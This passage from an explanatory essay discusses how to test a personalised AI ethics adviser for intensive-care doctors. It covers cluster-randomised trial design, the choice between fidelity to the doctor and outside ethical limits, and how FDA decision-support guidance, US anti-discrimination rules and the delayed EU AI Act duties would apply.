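An adviser can pass all six earlier stages and still make its user worse, since none of them measures what she does after taking its advice. Measuring that requires a trial with many doctors, each with a personal adviser. The trial should randomise doctors rather than patients, because a doctor who absorbs a habit from her adviser will carry it over to the patients she treats without it. If doctors on the same ward are likely to discuss the advice, the trial should randomise whole hospitals. The comparison group should fill in the same forms without seeing a prediction, in case pausing to fill in a form is what helps.

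Four outcomes matter:

- Consistency, measured by repeating invented cases without the adviser.
- Bias, measured with pairs like those in the third stage, again without the adviser.
- Willingness to revise, measured by giving doctors good new evidence against one of their habits.
- Effects on patients, including survival, disability a year later, and whether treatment followed their known wishes.

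Suppose the hospital corrects the adviser's bias and overconfidence, and others build similar advisers for a trial on invented patients. Eighty doctors use them for six months and 80 do not. The advised doctors repeat 93 per cent of their verdicts, compared with 87 per cent in the other group, and neither group treats drug users differently from other patients. Then all 160 read a sound new study showing that frail patients recover more often than doctors had thought. Forty of the unadvised doctors change how they judge such patients, but only 24 of the advised ones do. The advisers have entrenched their users' judgements, yet they would have looked successful in a trial that measured only consistency and bias.

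Trials with real patients should come last, and they will be slow. Detecting a rise in deaths from 20 to 21 per cent with the usual statistical power would take more than 25,000 patients in each group. To interpret the survival figures, researchers would also need to know what the patients wanted.

The trial should also record how much the advice influences decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* distinguishes support, which leaves the clinician's assessment and options largely intact, from "effective decision influence". A system labelled as advisory can have that influence if clinicians routinely defer to it or find it hard to deviate from its advice. The paper argues that the ethical burden grows as the system becomes more influential and as the consequences become harder to reverse. The consequences of advice about withdrawing life support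 are among the hardest to reverse.

Somebody other than the developer should write the test cases and run the trial. People from Councyl co-wrote the studies of the Dutch aid. In the kidney research, Keswani and colleagues disclose that Sinnott-Armstrong founded and owns the company Patient Preference Predictors. Neither fact discredits the results, but a developer who chooses the paired cases can easily overlook an important bias.

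### Fidelity or an outside standard?

Dr Maas's adviser failed the third stage by a standard she had set. If, after long reflection, she were to decide that drug use should count against a patient, an adviser that reproduced this view would match both her considered judgement and her reasons. Whether it should pass depends on what the test is for.

People who favour fidelity can argue that a personal adviser's only job is to reflect the user's own morality. If it corrects her by a standard she rejects, it presents someone else's morality as her own, and she has no reason to accept the advice as hers. Testers can also measure fidelity without first settling disputes in moral philosophy, whereas direct measures of moral quality tend to build in a contested view. For example, *Consistency Is Not Validity* acknowledges that its fable test accepts only one moral for each fable, and that all five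 of its ethical frameworks come from Western philosophy. Fidelity need not mean copying a user's worst habits, since its defenders can choose her considered judgements as the target.

The best opposing argument is that an accurate description of how somebody judges cannot justify what happens to somebody else. In *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI*, Lozano (2026) argues that models of moral judgement can inform the design of medical decision support, but that its legitimacy has to come from a transparent process involving the people it affects. The idea comes from the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel, Jürgen Habermas and Adela Cortina. Lozano also discusses a proposal by Lysaght and colleagues, which requires professional integrity, justice, public benefit, transparency and accountability. In their intensive care example, a hospital may be justified in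 adopting a prognostic system to spare patients useless and painful treatment, but patients have reason to worry if it does so mainly to save money. Comparing a doctor's judgements with those of a model of her would not reveal which motive the hospital had.

An outside standard does not provide a correct answer for every test case, though. Public benefit and a patient's interests can conflict, and an unconscious patient cannot join the discussion. Past decisions by ethics committees do not solve this problem either. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* warns that doctors and patients may credit a tool built on such decisions with more authority than it has, because hard moral cases usually have no objectively correct answer. Outside standards seem more useful for setting limits. They can forbid the use of certain features, or require the doctor to follow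 a valid refusal, and leave the remaining choices open.

An adviser for a private user can reasonably aim to match that person's considered judgement, within the law. If Dr Maas asks whether to eat the lamb her hosts have cooked, she is the one who has to live with the answer, and she can decide which features count. The same is true of a patient choosing her own treatment. A side effect such as swollen fingers matters more to a pianist than to most people, and an adviser that ignored this in favour of a general standard would serve her badly. The case for matching the user's judgement weakens as the effects on other people grow, so an adviser on how to treat one's employees or children also needs outside limits.

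In intensive care, the patient bears the consequences, so Dr Maas cannot decide alone which features the adviser must ignore. These must include the features that the law and her profession rule out, whatever she concludes after reflection. An adviser that counted drug use against patients should fail even if she sincerely approved. Testers should also check whether the adviser defers to the patient's wishes when they are known. Omeljančiuk and colleagues hold that clinical decisions should rest on a dialogue between clinician and patient, and closely matching the doctor's past decisions does not replace that dialogue.

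How strict the test should be also depends on the form of the advice. Lozano cites a review by Poszler and Lange that distinguishes systems that guide a user's deliberation from systems that steer her towards a predetermined outcome. An adviser that only asks Dr Maas why two of her verdicts differ could reasonably face a less strict test than one that recommends withdrawal, provided the trial confirms that the adviser's questions do not steer her.

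### Rules that apply in 2026

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that does not bind the agency or developers, explains when decision support escapes that category. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a continuous heart trace.
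2. It works from medical information about the patient, or from other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

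Dr Maas's adviser would probably have trouble meeting the second criterion. The FDA expects the other medical information to be independently verified, reliable and supported by evidence, and one doctor's past choices are none of these in the relevant sense. The guidance allows sets of standard orders tailored to a clinician's preference, but only if they are evidence-based.

Software is more likely to meet the third criterion if it displays options than if it gives an instruction. The FDA says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software otherwise qualifies. That exception would not apply when both withdrawing and continuing treatment are defensible, which is when Dr Maas wants advice.

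Under the fourth criterion, software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check it. The FDA notes that people over-rely on automated suggestions more when they have to act fast. Software for decisions that a team can discuss over several days might qualify. The developer should also describe the data and the method in plain language, report the validation results, and flag missing information about the patient. The description could use results from the first six stages.

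Software that advises patients or their relatives counts as a medical device. A program that predicted the wishes of the man on the ventilator would therefore count as one if it were meant for his daughter to use, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk software.

American hospitals also have duties under anti-discrimination law. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money (Federal Register, 2026). A 2024 rule applied this ban to decision support tools. According to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*, the rule requires those it covers to take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use these tools. A federal court has since struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity,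 but the US Department of Health and Human Services (2026) says its core protections remain in effect.

Age is on that list and has a large weight in Dr Maas's model. An American hospital would need legal advice on whether the weight reflects older patients' chances of recovery or simply counts age against them. The third stage could also help to distinguish the two, using pairs of patients with different ages and the same stated prognosis.

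The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on high-risk systems, but lawmakers have postponed them. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the law firm CMS. A European hospital trying out a personal adviser in 2026 would still have to follow medical device law if the software counted as a device, but it could not yet rely on the AI Act's high-risk rules to make the developer test the adviser.
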